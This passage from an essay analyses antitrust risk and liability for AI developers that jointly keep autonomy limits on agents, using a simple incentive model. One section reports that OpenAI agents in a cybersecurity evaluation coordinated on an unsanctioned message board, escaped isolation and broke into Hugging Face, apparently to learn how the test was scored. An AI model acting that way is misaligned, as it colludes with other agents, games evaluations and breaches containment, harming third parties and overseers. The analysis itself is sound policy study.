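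The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It argues that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that the complaint doesn't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. It objects to rivals acting together, but accepts that each company may slow down by itself.

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as a sign of intent.

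A waiver seemed unlikely in late 2026. Huamani quotes Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, as saying "there is no world" in which he would give the companies one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a waiver for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A similar suit over an autonomy limit might be easier to bring, because subscribers could point to their loss more directly. A shared rule that agents must stop for approval would reduce the convenience of a product they already pay for, whereas a slowdown withholds products that don't exist yet and whose value is uncertain. The companies could answer that the rule prevents accidents, but they would have to persuade a court that they needed to adopt it jointly.

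Legal risk has a precise effect on the incentive to keep a limit. Suppose each developer expects lawsuits to cost it an amount c in every period for as long as the limit lasts, and a deviator escapes that cost from the next period. In the running example,

T = 0.15 / (0.05 − c).

In a flat market, where F is 4, the limit fails once c exceeds 0.0125, which is 5% of each developer's profit. Growth raises this threshold, but only while developers expect growth to continue.

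Antitrust law interferes less with punishment, because a developer that lifts its own limit after a rival has done so is competing, which the law encourages. Developers would take a much greater legal risk if they met to decide whether someone had broken the limit, or agreed on a joint response. That pushes them towards a limit that each can interpret and enforce alone, such as a visible default setting. Rules that need discussion, for instance about whether approving a whole plan counts as approving each step, become legally riskier.

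Even public announcements may be legally risky. Companies that can't negotiate in private often use them to show rivals what they intend, and the plaintiffs in this case argue that the announcements themselves are the agreement.

### What the Hugging Face break-in cost OpenAI

Unrestrained agents can also harm the developer that runs them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

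OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

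The direct victim was another company, so without a suit like California's, much of the harm would not have reduced OpenAI's profit. If lifting an autonomy limit exposes a developer to an expected liability of l in every period, the required ratio in the running example becomes

T = (0.15 − l) / (0.05 + l).

With a liability l of 0.009, less than 1% of market size, T falls below 2.4, and an all-or-nothing limit holds even in the year before the foreseen 40% bust.

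California's suit makes the limit easier to keep by raising the cost of running agents without adequate safeguards, while the subscribers' suit makes it harder by raising the cost of agreeing to restrain them. If the two expected costs were equal, the limit would be slightly easier to keep than with no lawsuits, because a developer that breaks it faces liability for its agents at once but escapes the antitrust cost only later. With both costs at 0.01, T is 2.8.

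This calculation assumes that developers avoid the liability by keeping the limit, but the break-in raises doubts about that. The agents got past restrictions meant to contain them during a test inside OpenAI, which had not lifted a limit to win customers. A shared rule for products on sale would not have prevented this, so a developer that followed the rule could have had the same accident. Liability for such accidents gives every developer a reason to contain its own agents better. It supports a shared limit only if that limit covers the agents developers use and test themselves, which are also the hardest for rivals to observe.
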